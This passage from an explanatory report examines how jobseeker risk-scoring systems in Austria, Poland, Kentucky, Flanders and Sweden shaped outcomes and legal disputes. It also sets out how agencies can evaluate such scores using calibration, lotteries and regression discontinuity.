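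The AMS replied that its caseworkers would make the decisions and that the score was only a "second opinion". Its guidelines told caseworkers to discuss the result with the jobseeker and to record any disagreement. The authority answered that nobody outside the AMS could enforce these internal guidelines, and that caseworkers with little time might simply adopt the computer's result. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, holding that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement. The court declined to consider the separate question of whether caseworkers would follow the guidelines in practice.

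Three years later the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends that score to the bank, which decides whether to lend. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the scoring because it did not know how the scores were calculated.

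Two weeks after that ruling, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied it to the AMS. The court rejected the authority's argument that the law must mention profiling, and held that the existing law was clear enough for the AMS to use personal data, including health data, to assess people's chances of finding work. But it overturned the lower court's judgment on Article 22. It reasoned that a caseworker's final say does not by itself take a system outside Article 22, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that caseworkers would not rely on the score alone, but the score could still determine a person's group. The lower court had not established what else caseworkers would consider or how much weight they would give it, so the supreme administrative court sent the case back for a new hearing. The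 judges added that no provision in the law governing the AMS would permit this kind of automated decision.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban for a second time. It found that caseworkers kept full authority to decide and could use other information to depart from the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The system had never gone into regular use, so there was no long record of how often caseworkers would depart from the score in practice.

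The AMS won too late for the ruling to matter in practice. The ban had also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Almost all of a development worth about 2.5 million euros was lost. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said the agency would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting continued use of AMAS, but by then no usable system remained. The data protection authority could still seek an extraordinary appeal, but even a successful one would not affect jobseekers. Some accounts, including the abstract of the 2020 paper by Allhutter and colleagues, describe AMAS as in use from 2020 because they date from before the ban, when the AMS still expected a national launch that year.

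Neither the Court of Justice nor the Austrian judges set a figure for how often staff must depart from a score before the decision counts as theirs. An employment service could count how often its caseworkers change the computer's result, but a caseworker who agrees with the score 95% of the time may have stopped thinking about it, or may have reached the same view independently in most cases. To find out which, the service would need to record what caseworkers conclude before they see the score, as the Swiss trial in Fribourg did.

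### Poland's third profile

Poland introduced its system in May 2014. Critics had accused labour offices of giving individual clerks too much discretion, treating people differently from one district to another, and giving the best programmes to the most employable people. The system's supporters presented an algorithm as the solution, saying it would assess everyone in the country the same way (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*).

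A clerk sat with each jobseeker and completed a 24-question computer questionnaire. According to Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people*, the answers measured the person's distance from the labour market and their readiness to enter or return to it. The computer added up points for the answers and assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of support they could get.

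| Profile | Whom it was meant for | Support available |
|---|---|---|
| I | People able to find work largely by themselves | Mainly job offers, with careers advice or some funding in justified cases |
| II | People who needed help to become employable | Nearly all labour market programmes |
| III | People judged far from the labour market | A social integration programme, special programmes, supported employment or referral to a contractor |

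People in profile III normally could not get the training, work placements and start-up grants open to those in profile II. About a third of unemployed people were in profile III, and they had no right of appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The reform was supposed to stop clerks from favouring the most employable people, but it made the informal disadvantage of those in profile III an official rule.

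The Polish profiles were not risk scores in the sense used so far. In a statistical analysis of the Polish tool, *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. The designers had also misapplied a psychometric model, relied on unreliable data and defined the main variable badly. A person in profile III therefore received no probability of finding work that later events could confirm or refute. The profile still implied a forecast by labelling the person as having little potential for employment, and it restricted their support accordingly.

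Clerks could change the profile that the computer proposed, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Allhutter and colleagues cite this as a warning that staff may approve a computer's results without question. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, reports that many clerks let the computer decide, but others adjusted the profile. If some did so by changing an answer in the questionnaire, the official count of changed results would miss them. The same research found that clerks became more suspicious of jobseekers who asked how the computer had reached its result.

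A system comes close to the situation in the SCHUFA case if staff accept nearly every result and the result excludes the jobseeker from most programmes. No court tested the Polish system on this point, because it ended four years before that ruling.

Panoptykon led the public criticism. The ministry had kept the scoring rules confidential, so jobseekers could not find out which answers had put them in profile III. Panoptykon Foundation (2016) also argued that the system led to discrimination because it scored people on factors such as disability and where they lived. The rules had not gone through the usual parliamentary process. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* objects that the ministry made what was really a political choice about public services without consulting unions, employers or civil society groups.

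Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the system in 2018 and judged it ineffective and liable to discriminate. In June of that year the Constitutional Tribunal upheld a complaint from the Commissioner for Human Rights. It ruled that the constitution required an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, to specify which personal data the offices could collect for profiling. The government could have passed such a law and kept the profiles, but it abolished them in 2019.

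### The missing measurement

Polish labour offices put a very large number of people into profile III over five years, but no published study seems to have measured how much longer this kept them unemployed. Comparing results across the three profiles would not show this, because the questionnaire was meant to pick out people who would have struggled anyway. A better test would compare people whose points put them just inside profile III with people who narrowly missed it, much as the Danish researchers compared jobseekers on either side of an age limit. Even this comparison could be misleading if clerks had adjusted the answers of clients they wanted to keep out of profile III.

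The AMS never used AMAS to decide who got a programme place, so Austria had no effect to measure. Researchers have simulated the Austrian rule on Swiss records, but the results depend on assumptions about how programmes affect people.

The claim that these systems would make, or did make, their own forecasts come true is therefore an inference from their design. It depends on whether the programmes would have helped the people who lost access to them. Estimates by Eppel and colleagues suggest that they would have in Austria, but this remains an assumption for Poland.

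## What happened where a poor score meant more help?

If an agency gives extra help to people with poor scores, and the help works, those people do better than their scores predicted, which is what the agency wants. The United States, Flanders and Sweden all use scores this way. A randomised experiment in Kentucky found that calling people in made them leave benefit sooner, although many left before they had received any help. In Flanders the score selected few people, so it could not change much. In Sweden the score has more influence, but the most detailed study compares caseworkers' choices with the tool's and does not measure how much the programmes help.

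### Kentucky's tied scores

Under the American system of 1993, Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, claimants whom a state calls in must attend services early in their claim to keep their benefit. Each state designed its own version. Kentucky hired economists at the University of Kentucky, who used five years of claims to predict what share of their entitlement new claimants would draw. Their model used local economic conditions and claimants' characteristics, except for sex, age, race, ethnicity and veteran status, which federal rules barred.

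On Kentucky's 20-point scale, claimants whom the economists expected to draw 95–100% of their benefits got a 20, those at 90–95% got a 19, and so on in steps of five percentage points. A group of claimants picked at random would have drawn 66.6% of their possible benefits, while the group picked by score would have drawn 78.3%. A group picked with perfect foresight would have drawn about 93%, so the score achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over random selection.

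Each local office filled its places from the top of the list, and in some weeks the places ran out partway through a group with the same score. If ten claimants had an 11 and seven places were left, the economists chose seven at random and exempted the other three. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2002) used these ties as an experiment. The people in a tie had claimed at the same office in the same week and had the same score, so only chance decided which of them had to attend.

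The ties produced 286 groups, half of them with four people or fewer. Together they contained 1,236 claimants who had to attend and 745 who did not. All had claimed between October 1994 and June 1996, when Kentucky's economy was so strong that offices had room for 83% of claimants and seldom needed to break a tie. The experiment therefore covers only about one in forty of the people Kentucky called in. The claimants in the experiment had scores from 6 to 19, so it offers no direct evidence about people who scored 20, whose forecasts were the worst.

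### What the letter did

Claimants who had to attend collected benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks than those who did not have to, and earned $1,054 more over the year after they claimed. They also received $143 less in benefits, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The profiling cost about $12 for each person called in, including staff time and the university's contract.

The fall in weeks on benefit is too large to match the fall in payments. The average weekly payment was about $168, so 2.2 fewer weeks should have saved about $370, but payments fell by only $143, which is equivalent to 0.85 of a week. Black and colleagues traced the gap to people who returned for a second spell on benefit, who were more common in the group that had to attend. For some of them, the state's records seem to have included the second spell in the money paid but not in the number of weeks. They think this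 exaggerates the fall in weeks modestly, but judging by the payments alone, the error could account for more than half of the fall.

By either figure, the forecast led to action that partly prevented the outcome it predicted. Most claimants could draw benefit for 26 weeks, so one step on Kentucky's scale equalled 1.3 weeks. Calling a person in reduced the benefit they drew by about two thirds of a step if the payments figure is right, or about one and two thirds steps if the weeks figure is right. On average, someone called in with a score of 16 drew about as much benefit as the model would have predicted for someone with a 15 or a 14.

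The services explain only part of this. Claimants received their first benefit cheque in the second week and the letter about compulsory services in the third or fourth, with an orientation session within ten working days after that. Many people left benefit at about the time the letter arrived. The extra earnings also came early, in the first two quarters after the claim, and over the next four quarters the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly. This is what one would expect if the letter had prompted people to return to work sooner, since a gain from services that made them more employable should have lasted longer.

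Most of the services were too slight to change anyone's skills much. Staff referred about three quarters of orientation attendees to job-search help, which typically took four to six hours, and 14% to education or training. Black and colleagues describe the obligation to attend as a tax on leisure. A person who could find a job fairly easily but was in no hurry might take one to avoid the appointments, while someone who was struggling might welcome them.

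In the invented example of 1,000 jobseekers, support that did nothing left the forecast unchanged. In Kentucky, however, support could have made the forecast wrong without helping anyone, if enough people wanted to avoid the support.

The Danish results showed that people can leave benefit without finding work. In Kentucky, the rise in average earnings suggests that many people did find jobs, but others could have given up their benefit without finding one. The state's records also miss earnings from informal work and from jobs across the state line, and six of Kentucky's seven metropolitan areas lie on the border.

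### Did it matter who had the highest scores?

Kentucky gave programme places to people with the highest scores first. If that was the best use of the places, the programme should have had a larger effect on people with higher scores, but Black and colleagues found little sign of this. On this evidence, the state could have saved about as many weeks of benefit by choosing people at random. The programme would then have made fewer of the most pessimistic forecasts wrong and more of the less pessimistic ones.

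The results also suggest that the programme helped people most if they would otherwise have spent a moderate time on benefit. That does not by itself justify serving people with middling scores, as American states may now do, because the score only loosely predicted how long people would actually have stayed on benefit. If the people who gained most had been concentrated at middling scores, the effect should have been larger there, but the experiment found no such pattern. It might have missed a modest one, because it had only about 2,000 people spread over fourteen scores.

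### Checks and services under RESEA

The United States now runs a successor called Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessments (RESEA). NELP's *RESEA Research Digest 2018* (2018) traces the name to two older practices. Reemployment services meant counselling, tests, job referrals and training. Eligibility reviews, which agencies had carried out under various names since the 1980s, checked that claimants were looking for work effectively and still qualified for benefit.

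Combining help with a review makes it harder to say why a forecast failed. A claimant who leaves benefit after an invitation may have found a job with the agency's help, taken one to avoid the appointment, or expected to fail the review.

Experiments that predate RESEA give some idea of what each part can do. According to Black and colleagues, a trial of stricter job-search checks in four states found at most a small deterrent effect, while programmes that combined stricter checks with help in looking for work had stronger effects and passed cost-benefit tests. In another experiment, which used scores to choose participants as Kentucky did, structured help with job search cut time on benefit by 1.13 weeks and payments by $182 per person in Washington, DC, but by only 0.41 weeks and $39 in Florida.

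Kentucky's effect is the largest of the three in weeks but smaller than Washington's in money, which is another reason to doubt the figure of 2.2 weeks. Washington and Florida both used scores to choose people for help with job search, yet the saving in one was more than four times the saving in the other, so the selection rule alone does little to determine the saving.

### Flanders: a score that rarely decides

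In Flanders, jobseekers can be selected for job-search counselling by an algorithm or a counsellor, or can select themselves. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared the algorithm's selection with the other two in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people they studied.

A score that decides who gets help in only a few cases can change few of the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 jobseekers the agency fills 50 of its 500 places from the top of the list and splits the other 450 evenly between the two groups. Long-term unemployment in the higher-risk group then falls from 52.5% to 51.75%, whereas filling every place by score would bring it down to 45%. Evaluators of the whole service would probably not detect such a small change, and could easily conclude that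 targeting by score does not work when the agency had used it for only a tenth of its places.

Ernst and colleagues also found that counsellors appeared to have useful knowledge about people's chances of finding work that the score didn't capture. This is plausible, since a counsellor may learn from talking to a client that the client has an interview coming up or has stopped applying for jobs.

Counsellors act on what they know about jobseekers, which makes it hard to measure how much they know. Comparing people with the same score, to see whether those a counsellor picked out stayed unemployed longer, would be misleading because those people also received counselling. Their results would understate the counsellor's knowledge if the counselling helped them, and overstate it if the counselling delayed their return to work. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, makes this general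 criticism of the Flemish study, which does not account for the effect of caseworkers' decisions on jobseekers' outcomes.

Rambjer cites a randomised pilot by Behncke and colleagues, published in 2006, which gave some caseworkers a targeting tool and others none. Caseworkers often did not follow its recommendations, and the pilot found no significant difference in employment.

### Sweden's three results

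Sweden gave its score a larger role. Its employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, began a major reform in 2019. It handed job-search help to private firms and left its own caseworkers mainly to decide who should get which support. The government had made long-term unemployment its priority, and the service introduced a statistical assessment tool to direct programmes towards the people most at risk. The service says profiling helps its officers judge which measure suits each jobseeker best.

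Rambjer used internal documents and interviews with staff to describe how the tool worked in 2022. The model used 26 inputs to estimate a person's chance of finding a full-time job within six months and their chance of finding a part-time one, and the tool added the two together. The sum ran from 0 to 1, and a low number meant a poor outlook, as in Austria. The tool used cut-offs to turn the number into one of three results. Caseworkers saw the result but not the number.

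| Result | What it implied | What the person got | What the caseworker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | Close enough to work to manage alone | Digital self-service tools | Could choose intensive support; needed a committee's approval for job-search assistance |
| Job-search assistance | Suitable for coaching | A private provider's coaching, CV and interview training, and job referrals | Strongly advised not to depart from the result; had to record a reason |
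| Intensive support | In need of deeper support | Training, education, language courses, or an assessment at a local office | Could choose independent search; needed a committee's approval for job-search assistance |

The middle result leads to Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"), the programme at the centre of the current dispute. In 2022, people with either of the other results were largely shut out of it, because a caseworker who disagreed with the result had to persuade a committee. Until 8 September 2022, most people could not get the middle result before they had been unemployed for 250 days. After that date, the wait was 180 days. During the wait, people with scores below 0.2 got intensive support, and those with higher scores were assigned to independent search. The cut-off then rose with time, so someone whose score stayed the same could qualify for help later.

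Giving more help to people with poor scores can therefore still leave others without the help they need. If the tool wrongly rates someone as close to work, they search alone and may not find a job as predicted because they lacked support. The agency limits the damage by reviewing such cases every six months and letting jobseekers ask for a meeting sooner.

The service's own evaluations give reason to expect such mistakes. Rambjer reports that in 2020 the service's staff checked case files by hand and found that 20–25% contained a note of a job or full-time course that was missing from the register. The service had trained the model on that register, so some successes counted as failures in the training data. The model also relied heavily on figures for a person's postcode, such as local unemployment and income, so it was poor at distinguishing between neighbours. In 2023 the service put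 the tool's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. It updated the model that April because of the poor performance.

### When caseworkers overrule the tool

Rambjer asked whether caseworkers improved on this rather weak tool. The study covers 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 caseworkers at central offices, which hold first meetings remotely. Jobseekers there book a time without choosing a caseworker, so chance largely determines which one they get. The caseworkers do not deliver the programmes or monitor the job search, so differences in their clients' results should mostly reflect how they assigned jobseekers to programmes.

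Rambjer judged the choices by whether programmes go to the people with the weakest prospects of finding work on their own, and by whether as many people as possible end up in work. These two standards conflict if programmes do more for people with better prospects.

To judge the tool's choices by the first standard, Rambjer needed to know what share of the people it would have left to search alone would have found work without a programme. Caseworkers had sent some of those people on programmes, so Rambjer estimated the share by comparing stricter and more lenient caseworkers, a method borrowed from research on American bail hearings.

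In an invented example, the tool would leave 75% of jobseekers to search alone. Some caseworkers leave 70% of this group to search alone, and 63% of the people they leave find work. For caseworkers who leave 80% of the group, 62% of those left find work, and for caseworkers who leave 90%, 61% do. The trend points to 60% for a caseworker who followed the tool and left the whole group to search alone. Rambjer could then compare that 60% with the result for a caseworker who also left 75% of all clients to search alone but chose different people. The method depends on the trend continuing in the same way up to 100%.

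In the real data, the employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the tool had chosen that group. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. The gap reflects caseworkers leaving more people with weak prospects to search alone and giving programme places to people who needed them less, rather than a loss of jobs.

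Poor judgement does not seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job-search assistance. Clients who were said to have a good chance of finding work did better than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were often pursuing other aims. Their instructions allowed this, since they were supposed to consider a programme's likely effect and the jobseeker's wishes as well as risk.

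Clients of caseworkers who departed from the tool more often were less likely to be in work at follow-up. Lock-in, where people are less likely to take a job while they are on a programme, might explain this, but Rambjer found the same result after leaving out everyone who was on a programme at the time. That check did not exclude people who had just finished a course. Twelve-month results were available for only about half the cases, and there were no results beyond twelve months.

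The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects as a group warranted. Caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more natives on programmes. Employment then fell among natives and did not change among immigrants. If the extra places caused that fall, the programmes did harm within the period studied, and sending people with favourable forecasts on them made those forecasts less likely to come true.

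The Swedish and Flemish findings are compatible, although the Swedish caseworkers at first look less well informed than the Flemish counsellors. The Swedish caseworkers seemed to recognise some clients with good prospects, but still chose a worse group overall, judged by need. They also had less opportunity to get to know jobseekers, who have no personal caseworker and may meet a different one each time.

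The study leaves out many of the people with the worst outlook. Rambjer excluded people aged 16–24, people the service had sent to special programmes after earlier long-term unemployment, and everyone who dealt with a local office, including those who needed an interpreter. The results also concern the model that the service updated in 2023. Above all, Rambjer compared two ways of choosing people for the same programmes. That comparison can show that following the tool would have sent more help to people at high risk, but it cannot show how many of their forecasts turned out wrong because of the help.

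### The inquiry of November 2026

Sweden's data protection authority, known as IMY, announced an investigation of the tool in November 2026. It had already made AI in the public sector one of its three priorities for the year, according to IMY's *News in English*. The trade-union magazine Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists the five questions that the authority wants to answer:

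- Is the use of the tool lawful?
- Is it necessary?
- How does the tool work?
- Does it make automated decisions?
- Has the service told jobseekers how it uses their data?

Tips from the public and press reports prompted the inquiry. According to Kollega, the newspaper Aftonbladet investigated the tool and reported that it was inaccurate, that caseworkers did not know how it worked, that jobseekers did not learn it had profiled them, and that lawyers had resigned in protest. Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, adds that the newspaper's coverage included claims of discrimination. The tool's inputs include gender, age, country of birth and disability. The American rules barred gender and age from Kentucky's model.

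The claim about secrecy conflicts with Rambjer's account, in which the service tells jobseekers that profiling is a key input to the caseworker's decision. Practice may have changed since 2022, or the service may give the information in a form that few people notice. The authority would have to establish both what the service publishes and what jobseekers see and understand.

Kollega reported that six people from the authority would begin with a full-day meeting with the service's staff on 24 November. According to *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* (Wallenrud, 2026), the authority planned to have the service demonstrate the tool in live use, with technicians, lawyers and managers there to answer questions, and then to interview caseworkers online over the following weeks. Wallenrud reports that the authority is also examining whether the service collects more data than the law allows,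 and that a formal decision should follow, with orders to correct any faults.

The interviews help show whether the decisions are automated, which depends, as in the Austrian case, on how heavily caseworkers rely on the result. Caseworkers' own accounts may not settle the question, since those in Fribourg underestimated how much the forecasts influenced them. Records of how often Swedish caseworkers depart from each of the three results would be better evidence. The rules also matter, since in 2022 the service discouraged caseworkers from rejecting a recommendation of job-search assistance and required a committee's approval to grant that assistance against the tool's advice.

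The service could be tempted to tighten those rules, since Rambjer found that clients did better when caseworkers departed from the tool less often. But the more closely caseworkers have to follow the tool, the harder it is for the service to argue that caseworkers rather than the tool make the decision.

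## How can an agency tell whether its score is changing outcomes?

Agencies usually check a risk score by comparing its forecasts with what happened later, as Sweden's employment service did when it put its tool's accuracy at 68%. This check cannot show whether the score is changing outcomes, and it can make a policy that leaves more people unemployed look better. To find out whether the score is changing outcomes, an agency has to compare similar people whom it treated differently. The most reliable way to do this is to make some of the decisions at random.

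### How a worse policy makes a score look better

In the invented example, 500 of the 1,000 jobseekers have a high score, 500 have a low one, and the agency has 500 places. With only two score values, the AUC is the average of the share of the long-term unemployed who had a high score and the share of everyone else who had a low one.

If the agency splits the places evenly, 262.5 of the 400 people who become long-term unemployed had a high score, which is 65.6%. Of the 600 others, 362.5 had a low score, which is 60.4%. The average of the two percentages is 63.0%, so the AUC is about 0.63. The table repeats this calculation for two other policies. Its last column shows how many forecasts come true if the agency predicts long-term unemployment for every high scorer and for nobody else.

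| Who gets the 500 places | Long-term unemployed | Share of them with a high score | Share of the others with a low score | AUC | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 400 | 65.6% | 60.4% | 0.63 | 625 |
| The lower-risk half | 425 | 70.6% | 65.2% | 0.68 | 675 |
| The higher-risk half | 375 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 0.58 | 575 |

Everyone has the same score under all three policies. Giving the places to the lower-risk half leaves the most people unemployed but produces the best AUC, because it widens the gap between the two groups' rates from 25 percentage points to 35. Giving them to the higher-risk half leaves the fewest people unemployed but produces the worst AUC, because it narrows the gap to 15 points. An agency that watched only the AUC would therefore rank the policies in the wrong order.

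Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a model can predict well when its forecasts affect outcomes. It can fit existing patterns, which they call learning, or its use can push outcomes towards its forecasts, which they call steering. When the places are split evenly, 375 forecasts are wrong. Moving all the places to the lower-risk half reduces the errors to 325 without changing the model, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

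The same difficulty arises outside employment services. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. The districts want those forecasts to turn out wrong, so it is hard to judge the model by how often they come true.

### A proof from medicine

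The pattern does not depend on the numbers in the example. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when a model can harm people and still rank them well. In their hypothetical case, a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with terminal cancer wants to give less of it because of the side effects. It now uses a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival.

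Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who benefited and giving it to patients who don't. Patients with fast-growing tumours then die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. This definition concerns how the model ranks patients, not any one forecast. If treatment helps both groups of patients and the hospital gives it only to those with good forecasts, the model is always self-fulfilling in this sense. The proof assumes that treatment, outcome and the one recorded feature that divides patients into groups are all binary. It also assumes that the hospital used to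 treat everybody or nobody and now treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on whom the agency helped before it used the score. In the jobseeker example, suppose the agency used to help nobody, or everybody, and now has 500 places to give out by score.

| Earlier policy | Places now go to the higher-risk half | Places now go to the lower-risk half |
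|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a place: 450 long-term unemployed, AUC 0.65 | 375 long-term unemployed, AUC 0.58 | 425 long-term unemployed, AUC 0.68 |
| Everybody had a place: 350 long-term unemployed, AUC 0.61 | 375 long-term unemployed, AUC 0.58 | 425 long-term unemployed, AUC 0.68 |

A fall to 0.58 means that outcomes improved if the agency used to help nobody, but worsened if it used to help everybody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret such changes, but few employment services could use their guide. Most have always helped some people and not others, and the proof does not cover that kind of mixed policy. In the medical setting, only one group's treatment changes, so harm to that group is harm overall. An agency with a fixed number of places has to take places from one group to give them to another, so the overall effect depends on both the first group's losses and the second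 group's gains.

A model's accuracy before anyone uses it doesn't protect against harm, because the conditions for harm don't depend on that accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models with a rising AUC in simulations with ordinary treatment effect sizes. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### What calibration can show

Calibration is a better warning sign than the AUC because it compares forecast and actual levels of risk, while the AUC measures only how well the scores rank jobseekers. If the agency fitted its scores while splitting places evenly between the higher-risk and lower-risk halves, then gave every place to the lower-risk half, long-term unemployment among high scorers would be 7.5 percentage points above the forecast. Giving every place to the higher-risk half instead would put it 7.5 points below.

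Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if, for each group, the treatment has not changed or has no effect. So if a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it, it has not changed anyone's outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment.

However, good calibration does not prove that an agency's policy is harmless. If the agency has never helped a group, its forecasts for that group can stay correct even though help would work. Calibration both before and after the agency introduces the score shows at most that the score changed nothing, and a better policy might still be available. Real scores also put many different people in the same band, so if a new policy helps some of them and harms others by the same amount, the band's average outcome stays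 the same.

Poor calibration is just as hard to interpret, because a recession could also raise the high scorers' rate by 7.5 points. Comparing total unemployment before and after the agency adopts the score has the same weakness, since other policies and the economy may also have changed.

### A lottery near the cut-off

An agency can separate the effect of its help from other influences by drawing lots among people with middling scores. It helps everyone above an upper cut-off and nobody below a lower one, and draws lots for those in the band between. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) calls this a tie-breaker design and describes it as a compromise between a strict ranking and a randomised trial. The agency can choose how wide to make the band. In *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018), a band of zero width is an ordinary cut-off and a band that covers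 everybody is an ordinary randomised trial. Kentucky's lotteries among claimants with tied scores used a band one score wide.

Suppose the agency ranks the 1,000 jobseekers, gives places to the top 400, and draws lots for the remaining 100 places among the next 200 people. Half of those 200 belong to the higher-risk group and half to the lower-risk group. Compared with a strict ranking, 50 higher-risk people lose a place and 50 lower-risk people gain one. As a result, 7.5 more people in the higher-risk group become long-term unemployed, and 2.5 fewer in the lower-risk group. In total, 380 people become long-term unemployed, compared with 375 under a strict ranking and 400 when the agency splits all the places evenly between the two groups.

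The lottery measures the average effect of offering a place to people in the band, provided that staff follow the draw and one person's place does not affect another's chances of a job. It can fail if sympathetic caseworkers find something similar for the losers, or if many winners never turn up, because both make the two groups more alike. It also doesn't measure the effect on the riskiest people, who always get a place.

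Many agencies fill places from waiting lists that put people with high scores first. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these agencies use a lottery to assign each applicant to a faster or slower queue, with better odds of joining the faster one for those in greater need. Staff then serve the queues in the usual order.

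Analysts cannot always compare people who got a place with people who did not. In a recession, for example, more people apply, fewer of them reach the front of the queue, and their prospects are worse anyway. Lee and colleagues therefore use only the part of the difference that comes from the draw. This measures the effect on people who got a place only because they drew a faster queue. The method assumes that a person's position affects the outcome only through whether they get a place, not when. This assumption is a poor fit for jobseekers, because a course may have a different effect in the second month of unemployment than in the eighth.

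### How many people does a lottery need?

The number depends mostly on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the rate of long-term unemployment without a place and p₂ the rate with one. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate in both directions and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each arm of the lottery is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

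For a fall from 40% to 35%, this gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 people with a place and 1,470 without. If the lottery covers a fifth of new jobseekers, the agency needs about 14,700 registrations. The German records that Bach and colleagues used suggest that more than four million new spells of unemployment begin each year, so the German agency could enrol enough people in a national lottery within days, but it would then have to wait a year for the results.

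| What the agency compares | Rates of long-term unemployment | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| A place and no place, in the invented lottery band | 45% and 35% | 370 |
| A place and no place, if the effect is half as large | 40% and 35% | 1,470 |
| The same, if only 70% of winners take up the place | 40% and 36.5% | 3,020 |
| Places by score, highest risk first, and places split evenly | 40% and 37.5% | 5,960 |

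The comparison in the last row needs the most people because the agency gives out 500 places under both policies. The policies differ only in who receives those places, so the effect of using the score is much smaller than the effect of a place. An agency could run a good trial of its programme and still have far too few people to tell whether using the score improves outcomes.

An agency can learn about people at every level of risk by giving everybody some chance of a place and raising that chance with the score. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, give a method for setting these chances so that the estimate of the programme's average effect is as precise as possible while enough places still go to people in greatest need. The chance of a place then follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero at the lowest scores and close to one at the highest.

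Wilder and Welle tested the method on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for public housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. They took the risks from real data but made up the effects of treatment. Their lotteries achieved 90% of the best possible targeting and needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a plain randomised trial. If the same ratios held for jobseekers, an agency that needed 2,940 people for a plain trial would need about 4,400 to 8,800 for a lottery.

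### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

An agency that refuses to draw lots can still compare people just above and just below a strict cut-off, as Harmon and colleagues did with the Danish age limits. Economists call this a regression discontinuity and treat a jump in outcomes at the cut-off as an effect of the help.

The method measures the effect only on people at the cut-off. It assumes that, without the help, outcomes would change smoothly with the score. This assumption fails if staff adjust answers to move favoured clients across the cut-off, as Polish clerks may have done, or if another benefit starts at the same score.

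The method also needs far more people than a lottery, because only those close to the cut-off are informative. In *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, Kluger and Owen (2021) proved that it needs about 2.8 times as many people as a tie-breaker lottery to estimate even the effect at a single score with the same precision. In the Allegheny County simulations, Wilder and Welle found that it needed 4 to 10 times as many people as a randomised trial, although the trial estimated a different quantity, the average effect on everybody.

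An evaluation of school dropout scores in Wisconsin illustrates the problem. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a score and a risk category for each student in the middle years, to help them prevent dropout. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 200,000 students and found that the forecasts sorted them well. About 97% of students in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk category. The paper also compared students on either side of the thresholds between categories. Moving into a higher-risk category seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%.

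After almost a decade of accurate forecasts, the state therefore could not tell whether they had helped anyone. It also could not have explained a small effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. The help may not have worked, or students labeled high-risk may have received no more help than anyone else.

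### Comparing offices, caseworkers and a group without scores

Lotteries for places and comparisons at a cut-off measure the effect of help. They can miss other ways a score changes outcomes, such as the extra attention caseworkers in Fribourg gave clients with good forecasts. To measure the effect of the whole system, an agency has to compare it with a service that does not use the score.

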